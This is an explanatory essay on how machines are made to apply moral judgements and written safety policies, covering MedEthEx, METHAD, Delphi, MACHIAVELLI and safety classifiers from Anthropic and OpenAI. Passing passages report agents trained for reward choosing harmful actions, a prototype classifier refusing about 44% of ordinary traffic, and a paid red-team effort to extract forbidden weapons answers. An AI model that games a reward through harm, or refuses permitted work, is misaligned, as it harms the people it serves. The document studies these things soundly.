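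The board could apply a moral theory, such as the principle that a clear-headed patient's refusal is final, in which case no threshold would apply to her. But people who disagree about the threshold will probably disagree about the principle too. To get around this, the board could ask what people would agree to behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what position they will occupy. On the ward, they wouldn't know whether they were going to be the woman at the window, the man next door or the patient who breaks a hip. If they wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome, they would have the robot call at almost any risk, but if they wanted the best result on average, they would still have to compare the two harms. Robinson points out that people can disagree both about what anyone would choose behind the veil and about how much that choice matters.

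If three members of a five-person board want the robot to call at a 10% risk and two want it to call at 2%, a majority vote sets the threshold at 10%, and the robot stays silent at a risk of 8%. If the board averages its members' thresholds, the threshold is 6.8%, and the robot calls. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since one member of the majority could ask for 20% and raise the average to 8.8%, which would silence the robot again. Both methods give every member an equal say, so fairness in that sense doesn't settle which one to use.

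The board could treat its disagreement as evidence, be 60% confident that the ratio is 9 and 40% confident that it is 49, and then minimise the expected harm. If an unwanted call counts as 1 on both views, a missed fall counts as 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 49, or 25, and the threshold is 1/26, or 3.8%. But the board could just as well count a missed fall as 1 on both views. An unwanted call then counts as 0.6/9 + 0.4/49, or about 0.075, and the threshold is 7.0%. The board's views are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from which harm it uses as the common unit. A patient with a 5% risk would get a call under the first threshold but not the second.

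| Method | Threshold | Robot's action at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Principle that a competent refusal is final | None | Stays silent |
| Veil of ignorance, avoiding the worst outcome | Close to 0% | Calls |
| Majority vote | 10% | Stays silent |
| Average of the members' thresholds | 6.8% | Calls |
| Evidence, with an unwanted call as the unit | 3.8% | Calls |
| Evidence, with a missed fall as the unit | 7.0% | Calls |

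Robinson considers moral theories the weakest of the three approaches, because they either ignore the disagreement or work only where people already agree. She finds that neither of the other two, voting and treating opinions as evidence, is better in general. A crowd's average opinion might be closer to the moral truth than one designer's, but if ethics is anything like physics, a vote would produce a folk theory with many mistakes. Treating opinions as evidence avoids relying on a vote, but people also disagree about what counts as good evidence in ethics.

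Her own proposal is to choose the method with the least "moral risk", meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong together with how bad that would be. That risk depends heavily on the quality of the information. A compromise based on guessing people's views on health care from their Amazon purchases may be riskier than one based on asking them. The proposal is harder to use for the threshold itself, because the board can't agree on how bad each mistake would be. It still gives the board a reason to check whether its answer depends on the method. Here it does, so the board should be wary of presenting any of these numbers as the consensus.

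### Preferences, consent and justification

A philosopher could object that surveys show what people want, and wanting something doesn't make it right. On this view, a larger sample only measures people's prejudices more precisely. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, preferred to save executives over homeless people, and few ethicists would accept that as a reason for a car to do so.

Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on the right rules for self-driving cars, their work would be useless if the public rejected the rules and refused to use the cars. This is a good reason to find out what people will accept, but it doesn't justify whatever they turn out to accept. Surveys of would-be buyers suggest that they would most readily accept a car that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, who have no say in the choice because they aren't buying the car.

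The political version of the reply is stronger. An automated car's weights work like a law, since they apply to people who never chose them and can't avoid them. Where reasonable people disagree, a company that imposes its own weights on everyone does something wrong even if the weights are good. Krügel and Uhl make a related argument based on contract theories, under which imposing a risk is acceptable only if the people affected have agreed to it. They suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as collective agreement. People would also be deciding calmly and in advance, which human drivers can't do in traffic.

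But a survey average doesn't show that each person at risk agrees. The German survey covered people aged 18 to 69, so it left out children and older people, many of whom get around on foot. Of its respondents, 93% had a driving licence. The survey took about four and a half minutes, which is little time to deliberate on a rule for a whole country. These faults can be partly fixed, for instance by surveying more people and giving them longer, but drivers, as the majority, could still outvote cyclists.

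The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) consistently stressed reducing risk and protecting vulnerable road users, but these principles aren't enough to set a weight. In one of the study's examples, staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become dangerous if the car hesitates for too long, so the aim of reducing risk doesn't determine when the car should overtake. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate automated cars, and changed the details of two trolley-like cases to see which principles would influence their judgments. Such interviews can bring out reasons, which a slider can't, but experts have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

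Goodall thinks developers can go ahead without consensus if ethicists help them find solutions that widely accepted principles can justify. Others want to combine lay intuitions with expert judgement. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method for doing so. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo and Möck (2024) defend a role for evidence about public preferences in regulating self-driving cars, and also examine its abuse.

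It is probably most defensible to use principles to rule out some answers and let the public choose among the rest. Germany's ban on distinctions by age would stand however many people wanted to save the young. How much extra room to give a cyclist is a better question for the public, since several answers are reasonable and everyone on the road has to live with the one a regulator picks. Researchers should report cyclists', drivers' and pedestrians' answers separately. If cyclists want twice as much room as drivers are willing to give, the average will satisfy neither group, and a regulator ought to know that before treating the average as a consensus.

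## Benchmarks of models that predict moral judgements

A regulator can use a survey to learn what people think about the cases it includes. To cover new cases, a designer can train a model on the answers to predict people's judgements. Researchers usually test such models by measuring how often their predictions match people's verdicts. This rate depends on whose verdicts are used, who describes each case to the model, and whether the same people would give the same answers a week later.

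### A rule learned from four patients

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which are obligations that a stronger duty can override. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, and Anderson and colleagues thought this would let anyone rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a program to learn a procedure for settling these conflicts from cases on which ethicists already agree.

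For each option, a person scores three duties. Nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good) are each scored from −2, for a serious violation, to +2. Respect for autonomy gets −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands her situation well enough and is free enough from outside pressure and from inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The table gives the four training cases, with the scores in that order.

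| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
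| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts the worse option's scores from the better one's, so the first case becomes −4, −4, +3. Inductive logic programming then looks for conditions that hold in all four cases and fail when the two options swap places. It found four, and one option is preferable to the other if any of them is true:

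- Autonomy favours it by at least 3.
- Autonomy and nonmaleficence each count against it by no more than 1, and beneficence by no more than 3.
- Nonmaleficence favours it by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.
- Beneficence favours it by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2.

The worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

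The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy. Twelve of the 14 cases outside the training set follow by common sense from the four inside it. For example, if a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one with milder consequences. The other two cases are refusals that aren't fully autonomous and would cause harm but no loss of benefit, a combination that appears in no training case. The program's search favors conditions that mention as few duties as possible, so its third condition leaves out beneficence and covers these two cases.

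The four cases don't establish that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, although Anderson and colleagues take the rule as support for this view, which is Ross's. Suppose another rule is to accept every fully autonomous refusal, and otherwise to add the level of harm (0, 1 or 2) to the level of lost benefit and try again if the total is 2 or more. This rule weighs harm and lost benefit equally and still gets all four cases right. The two rules differ in only one of the 18 cases, where there is some harm and no lost benefit. Anderson and colleagues expect to correct their rule when a new case contradicts it, so the remedy is to ask ethicists about that case.

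They also say that no set of fixed weights could capture how these duties relate, and two training cases show why. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The religious patient requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be more than 1.33 times n + b. The cancer patient requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so a must be less than n + b. No weights meet both conditions. But this result depends on the scoring, which puts only one point between a refusal that nobody may challenge and one that a false rumour produced. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +11 instead of +2, the weights n = 3, b = 1 and a = 1.5 would reproduce the learned rule in all 18 cases.

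That point can change the decision. On the ward, the rule would tell the nurse to accept a clear-headed woman's wish to walk to the window. If the nurse decided that the woman's fear of seeming frail was an inner constraint, the score would drop from +2 to +1, and any likely harm would be a reason to try again. MedEthEx asks questions to help its user choose the scores, but the user still has to judge how autonomous the refusal is. According to Nallur, nobody tested the program with users in a real setting.

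### Testing the rule against ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) generalised the method to any dilemma with two options. The program starts without any duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and gives the right answer, and the program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have the same scores but opposite answers, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. These reports are probably the most useful part of GenEth, since a team can use them to see where its members disagree. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't decide where ethicists genuinely disagree.

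One of the examples used with GenEth is a car that could take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. From six cases, GenEth learned a rule with five alternative conditions. Under the simplest conditions, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm to people.

Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer her back. This case wasn't among the six used for training. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it does better at staying in lane, but leaving her alone is also preferable because it does better at preventing harm. The rule therefore contradicts itself here, although it is consistent for its training cases. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every interaction and expect more cases to refine the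 rule, but someone has to think of a case like this one before it can be added.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 responses (88%), and on each question a majority of them agreed with it.

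The result is weaker than it looks because the program had learned from about 60% of the cases in the test, and one of the five respondents was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with the program in 95 of 112 responses (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. They disagreed with it most about whether to challenge a patient's refusal, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

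Neither program takes a probability as an input. Anderson and Anderson treat probability as something that affects a feature's value, and leave it to other parts of the system. Before GenEth could advise on the woman at the window, somebody would have to use a threshold to convert her 8% risk of falling into a whole number such as −1 or 0.

### A network fitted to 69 cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program that advises whether a medical intervention should go ahead. It covers a much wider range of hospital dilemmas than refusal. Its 20 inputs include how far the treatment would lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely each effect is, how much risk the patient will accept, and how capable she is of deciding. If she can't decide, the user enters how well an advance directive fits the situation or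 how well a relative knows her wishes.

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a named concept, such as "autonomy". It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. At each step, a node sums the values of the nodes that influence it, weighted by connection strength, and an S-shaped curve maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The steps repeat until the values settle, and the output node then gives a number from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). A genetic algorithm sets the connection strengths. It starts with random sets of strengths, keeps those that produce outputs closest to the ethicists' answers, and combines and alters them over many generations.

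Meier and colleagues chose 69 cases from published collections as their data. They rejected court rulings because what is legal isn't always ethical, and surveys of the public because they were too coarse for clinical detail. Where a book didn't suggest a solution, the team's ethicists entered the decision that a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach, so for those cases the network learned from predicted judgements.

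They trained the network on two thirds of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits. On average, its output differed from the ethicists' answer by 0.11 on training cases and 0.23 on test cases. If 0.5 or more counts as a yes, its output matched theirs in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. This second measure can count a small error as wrong and a larger one as right. For example, an output of 0.45 counts as wrong when the ethicists said 0.6, but 0.55 counts as right when they said 1.

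| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

With 69 cases, chance could move the overall figure by about ten percentage points either way, and the figure for mental health is based on only three patients. How good 75% is also depends on how often the ethicists favoured treatment. If they had done so in 60% of cases, a program that always recommended treatment would have scored 60%. Meier and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say the network needs hundreds more cases.

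The network's most serious mistake concerned competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. Its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer, so it could recommend treating a patient against her will when the ethicists were clearly opposed. The network had learned from many of its training cases that a large benefit with few side effects is a strong reason to treat. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding case variations in which the patient's autonomy determined the answer.

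MedEthEx got this right from one training case, because a single condition in its rule can decide the outcome regardless of the other duties. A network that adds up influences has to learn a connection strong enough to outweigh all the others combined, but only when the patient is competent. This difficulty seems a likely reason for the network's mistake, and it resembles the problem with fixed weights. The network handles uncertain and partial information better than a logical rule does, but it protects an absolute right less strongly.

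The inputs can also be wrong. Meier and colleagues point out that people who haven't lived with a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have. If a doctor enters a low score for a patient who is content with her life, the network will undervalue a treatment that prolongs it, and a test that uses the same doctor's scores will not reveal the error.

*METHAD*, the project website of Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists more than two dozen published commentaries on their adviser. One of these, *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* by Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), treats accuracy as only one of two goals that a good decision in clinical ethics has to meet. Meier and colleagues concede a similar point, citing studies in which people cared as much about a fair process as about the outcome. They don't intend METHAD to work unsupervised, and suggest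 using it to train students or to give families informal guidance.

### Who should get the kidney

METHAD leaves out justice because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources, but choosing which of two patients gets a kidney is a question of justice. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose a recipient. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. The paper proposes a model that predicts what he, or the public, would say under better conditions.

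Their method has several steps:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should influence the choice, and which should not.
2. Remove duplicates and vague wording, and add features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Ask new participants whether the edited list is right.
4. Show people pairs of patients in which the features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney.
5. Use machine learning to find the model that best predicts each person's choices.
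6. Adjust the model to predict what the person would say without ignorance, confusion or bias.

The fourth step exists because people seem better at saying which features matter than how much they matter. Participants could also choose to flip a coin, which helps show which differences they consider too small to count.

In early results, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should have no influence. Nearly all said that urgency, time on the waiting list, chance of success, age and life expectancy should count. Most would also count smoking, drinking and drug use. Participants were divided over criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

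An invented example shows how the last two steps could work. Suppose patient A has ten extra years of life expectancy and drinks heavily. A model of a surgeon's preferences adds one point for the extra years and subtracts 0.8 for the drinking, and an S-shaped curve turns her total of 0.2 into a 55% chance that the surgeon picks her. Now suppose an experiment shows that the deduction for drinking shrinks to 0.2 points once surgeons learn that drinking didn't cause the disease. Her total rises to 0.8, and the model now estimates a 69% chance that the surgeon would pick her if he were better informed.

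Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg took this idea partly from Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Its philosophical basis is ideal observer theory, according to which, roughly, we are justified in thinking an act wrong if informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. They claim that such a model gives only evidence of what is right. If its prediction differs from the surgeon's judgement at 3 a.m., he has a reason to reconsider.

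The corrections are the boldest part of the proposal and the hardest to check. The designers can test the model's ordinary predictions against people's actual choices, but they can't test the corrected predictions this way because no surgeon is fully informed and unbiased. The corrections also involve ethical choices. If someone gives a feature great weight when she sees nine features of each patient but little when she sees three, she may be confused, or the other six may give her a good reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two are hard to tell apart. Leaving out race also won't remove its influence if the model uses a postcode that correlates with it.

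They also doubt that moral reasons have fixed weights. Many people think that having five children is a reason to give a patient the kidney, but not if she has been convicted of child abuse. A model can learn such interactions only from cases that contain them, and the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of features.

### People who change their answers

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expected people to judge the same case differently on different days, and later researchers measured how often they do. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, who chose between two kidney patients at a time in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients came up in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study, with 1,227 participants who passed all the attention checks. They saw six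 of the pairs twice in each session, and the researchers varied how many trade-offs each pair involved. Participants gave more stable answers to two of the six pairs than to the other four.

Instability in people's answers limits how accurately any model can predict them. Suppose a woman chooses patient A over patient B 90% of the time, and her answers vary at random. Any two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The best possible model always predicts A and is right 90% of the time. If her answers matched only 68% of the time, the best possible accuracy would be 80%. So a model that agrees with people in 80% of cases may already have reached the limit, and researchers can tell only by asking people the same question more than once.

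The designers also have to decide what a changed answer means. Suppose one participant alternates between A and B over six sessions, while another chooses A three times and then B three times. Both chose A half the time. The first probably has no settled view and might accept a random choice between the two. The second may have changed her mind for a good reason, in which case averaging her answers would give equal weight to a view she has abandoned. A surgeon who trained a model on his own judgements last year would want to know whether his answers vary because he has no settled view or because he has changed his mind.

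### Delphi and everyday judgements

Liwei Jiang and co-workers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021. Unlike kidney models, which use a short list of features, Delphi takes almost any short description of an act in English and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". They built it by training a language model on about 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from American crowdworkers. In their first preprint, human raters accepted about 92% of Delphi's verdicts, compared with 52% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

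Delphi could handle changes of context that a simple list of rules could not, but members of the public who tried it online soon found absurd answers. It could classify genocide as acceptable if the prompt said the act would make everybody happy. The 92% figure describes its accuracy on sentences like those in its training data, whereas the public looked for sentences on which it would fail. Anyone who wanted it to classify a particular act as acceptable would do the same.

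Zeerak Talat and co-workers objected to the project itself, arguing that Delphi turned a description of what some crowdworkers think into verdicts about what is right, and that pooling the crowdworkers' answers hid their disagreements. A one-sentence description of an act also leaves out most of what someone would need to know to judge it in real life. Jiang and co-workers replied that the model was descriptive and experimental, and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They also argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so refusing to teach them about morality isn't neutral.

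A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging cruelty needs some definition of cruelty, and a description of common opinion may be good enough for that. But a reply such as "it's okay" reads as a verdict, even with a disclaimer. The version of the paper published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 more accurately describes Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of US participants. It also reports that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases, and suggests combining learned judgements with explicit principles.

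### Steering an agent with a model of harm

A judgement predictor can also influence what a machine does. In 2023, Alexander Pan and co-workers released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choice-based text adventure games. They labelled the scenes for harms such as deception and injury to measure an agent's behaviour as well as its score. Agents trained to maximise their score tended to do more harm.

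The researchers then gave such an agent an "artificial conscience", a learned model that estimates whether an action is harmful. The agent subtracts a penalty from the value of any action that the model flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that betraying an ally is worth 10 points and has a predicted harm of 0.9, while keeping a promise is worth 7 and has a predicted harm of 0.1. If the penalty is 5 points times the predicted harm, betrayal is worth 5.5 after the penalty and the promise 6.5, so the agent keeps its promise and gives up the 3 extra points it would have earned by betrayal. If the multiplier were 3 instead of 5, the agent would betray its ally.

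In the games, steering reduced both harmful behaviour and the agents' reward. Whoever sets the penalty has to decide how much reward to give up, which is the same kind of choice as setting a threshold. As with any search against a predictor, the agent will also tend to find harmful actions that the model has missed.

### Ratings and mistakes

Some researchers test language models by asking people which answers they prefer. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 US adults compared ten pairs of written answers to ethical questions. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from GPT-4, which is now outdated. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later model, slightly above that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist.

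These ratings compare explanations, and a fluent explanation can make a poor verdict more convincing. Measuring only agreement with human verdicts avoids this problem, but a model can then score well by giving the right answer for a bad reason. The reason matters when advising surgeons, who can use it to spot a feature of the case that the model has overlooked. A hospital would do better to test both verdicts and explanations, and to have raters judge each verdict before they read its explanation.

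Agreement rates also weight every mistake equally. Suppose two advisers each match the ethicists in 90 of 100 cases, and ten of the 100 involve a competent patient's refusal. The first adviser gets all ten refusals wrong, while the second makes its ten mistakes over whether to offer a mildly useful drug. If overriding a refusal is 20 times as bad as the other mistake, the first adviser does 20 times as much harm with the same agreement rate. Meier and colleagues found the problem with competent refusals by looking at those cases separately, because an average over all 69 cases would have hidden it.

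Benchmarks should report how often the ethicists agree with one another alongside how often the model agrees with them. If two ethicists who work separately agree in 85% of cases, a model that agrees with each of them 85% of the time is about as close to them as they are to each other. The remaining 15% may be the cases that most need discussion, but a model that returns only the majority's verdict doesn't identify them. A prediction that 60% of ethicists would accept a refusal would at least show the nurse that ethicists are likely to disagree about it.

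## Tests of language models that apply written policies

A hospital can take a hard case to its ethicists, but a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions usually writes a policy, and a condition classifier decides whether each message falls under it. Language models now do this because they can work from rules in ordinary English, whereas people had to translate rules into logic for the SLEEC engines. Because the policy already defines what counts as harmful, tests of these systems mostly measure how closely a model follows the policy, and they can't show whether the policy is right.

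### Training on examples of the rule

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe safeguards that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, built to stop its models from helping people make chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. The rules form a "constitution" with two lists. One covers forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The other covers permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. The method works as follows:

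1. A language model writes questions and answers for the categories in both lists.
2. The developers multiply these examples by translating and rewording them, and add harmless conversations that contractors supplied.
3. They train two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the chatbot's reply.
4. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops.

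Without the permitted list, a classifier would be trained only on forbidden content and could easily learn to treat any mention of a chemical as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues consider the list essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

They first set limits on wrongful refusals, then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most forbidden requests within those limits. For example, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on a set of real chatbot conversations. They didn't compare how bad the two kinds of mistake are, but choosing the half-point limit was still a value judgement, like choosing the ward's threshold.

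An early prototype was much stricter and refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get detailed answers from it to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody submitted a method that got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to get around, but the test did not penalize it for refusing harmless requests.

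Sharma and colleagues also estimated how this might affect the risk itself. They imagine a process with 50 steps, each of which a novice completes 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the most successful participant, they assume that someone facing the safeguards gets full instructions for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of completing all 50 falls from about 1 in 13 to about 1 in 470,000. They call the model illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, but a real person can notice a mistake and ask again.

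The improved version applied a constitution about chemical weapons. In an automated test, it refused more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden answers, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

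The extra refusals fell more heavily on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than the average suggests. As with the fall alarms, nearly all of these refusals will be false alarms, because real requests for help with weapons are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 asked for help with chemical weapons, the system would refuse about 380 harmless conversations for each one that did. Many people would accept that ratio for a rule about nerve gas, but probably not for one about rude language.

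*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small classifier that the company Astroware AI built in a similar way and released for anyone to download. Its constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intention, so that the classifier can't rely on keywords. They report that, across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

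The 4.3% isn't comparable to the increase that Anthropic measured, which was less than a tenth as large. Some of the benchmarks include harmless prompts that look dangerous, and most Claude users don't send prompts like that. *HaloGuard 1.0* also attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. That may be right, but HaloGuard's developers have an interest in that conclusion.

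### Reading the policy each time

A trained classifier learns a boundary from examples and doesn't receive the policy when it runs, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take the policy and the text together, reason in words, and return a label. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy. The same model could find posts about cheating for a gaming forum and fake reviews for a shopping site.

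In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which the company based the safeguard models, scored 52.2%. These scores understate how often the models were right on a single policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

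On two public tests of moderation, the smaller model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. It doesn't measure how often a model flags harmless text, and OpenAI doesn't report that rate separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. A model that catches 83 of them and wrongly flags 17 others has an F1 of 83%. A model that catches 95 and wrongly flags 34 has the same F1, but it flags twice as many harmless messages.

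| | Constitutional Classifiers | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Refused over 95% of attempts to get forbidden answers | Right under every policy at once in 46.3% of cases (larger model) |
| Wrongful refusals | Refusals rose by 0.38 points on ordinary traffic | No rate reported |
| Cost | 23.7% on top of the chatbot's own cost | Up to 16% of all computing in some launches (OpenAI's internal version) |
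| Changing the rule | Generate new examples and retrain | Edit the policy |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which design is more accurate. The compute figures are closer than they look, since an extra 23.7% is about 19% of the new total. But Anthropic estimated the compute needed to check every conversation, while OpenAI reduces compute by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only some content to Safety Reasoner.

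OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It seems sensible to train a classifier for a dangerous subject whose rules rarely change, and to use a model that reads the policy where the rules are new or differ from site to site. Such a model's written reasoning can also help a developer find out why it flagged something. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so it isn't a reliable record.

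### How much detail a policy needs

A model can't follow a policy accurately if the policy doesn't settle the case. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on AI security at Cisco, tested how much difference detail makes. They wrote long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment definition runs to more than 300 lines and includes required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples.

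Six language models labelled real ChatGPT conversations twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the long definition. The table shows how often the other five disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone in the conversation intended harassment.

| Model | Disagreements per 1,000, paragraph | Disagreements per 1,000, long definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
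| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |

For GPT-5.4 Mini, disagreement fell by a factor of 57, the largest improvement in the study. Detail mattered less for hate speech, where even the paragraph produced at most 5.6 disagreements per 1,000 about intent. The smallest general model, Nano, had trouble with the long documents. In nearly all its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged something that Opus hadn't, often because it matched a harmful word and ignored the exception that followed.

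Berlin and Swanda use disagreements to improve the policy. An AI tool traces each one to an unclear passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. One disagreement was over whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. That is an ethical choice, and people who write a one-paragraph policy may not know that they have left it open.

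Some of the improvement may come from narrower rules. The long definitions exclude fiction without a real target, for example, and in some categories few of the sampled conversations still counted as harmful (as few as 16 for harassment). Two models that each flag 2% of conversations can disagree about at most 4% of them, but if each flags 0.1%, they can disagree about at most 0.2%. A narrower rule would therefore produce more agreement even if it left out conversations that ought to count.

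The study also compared three people with three models, all using the long definitions, on 392 test conversations. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on about 118 conversations and the models on about 33. For harassment, the figures were similar, at about 17 and 15. The people often chose a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rule. A 300-line rule is hard to keep in mind, so adding detail to help the models may make a policy harder to use for the people who check the models.

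The leading models still disagreed with each other 191 times when given the long definitions. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model could cite a different passage of the same document, and the answer depended on how suspicious to be of the user. The definitions addressed this by stating how cautious to be, in words such as "high" or "moderate", but the models applied these words differently. Such an instruction sets a threshold, and it needs a number or many examples before everyone applies it in the same way.

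### Robot rules written from pictures

The authors of a policy can't foresee every hazard in a kitchen or a ward. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models invent the hazards and write the rules. The work comes from Google DeepMind, and the process has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary photograph from a video of a robot or person doing everyday tasks.
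2. Have a model suggest a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Have the model describe a situation and propose good, neutral and bad instructions for it.
4. Have it write rules that would prevent the bad ones.

The rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" was generated from a picture with a chainsaw on a table. The researchers then merged thousands of such rules into shorter constitutions. They also had a model look for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer and amend the rule to cover them. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient, so the amended version lets the robot minimise harm overall. Such an amendment works much like a hedge clause, except that a model proposed it.

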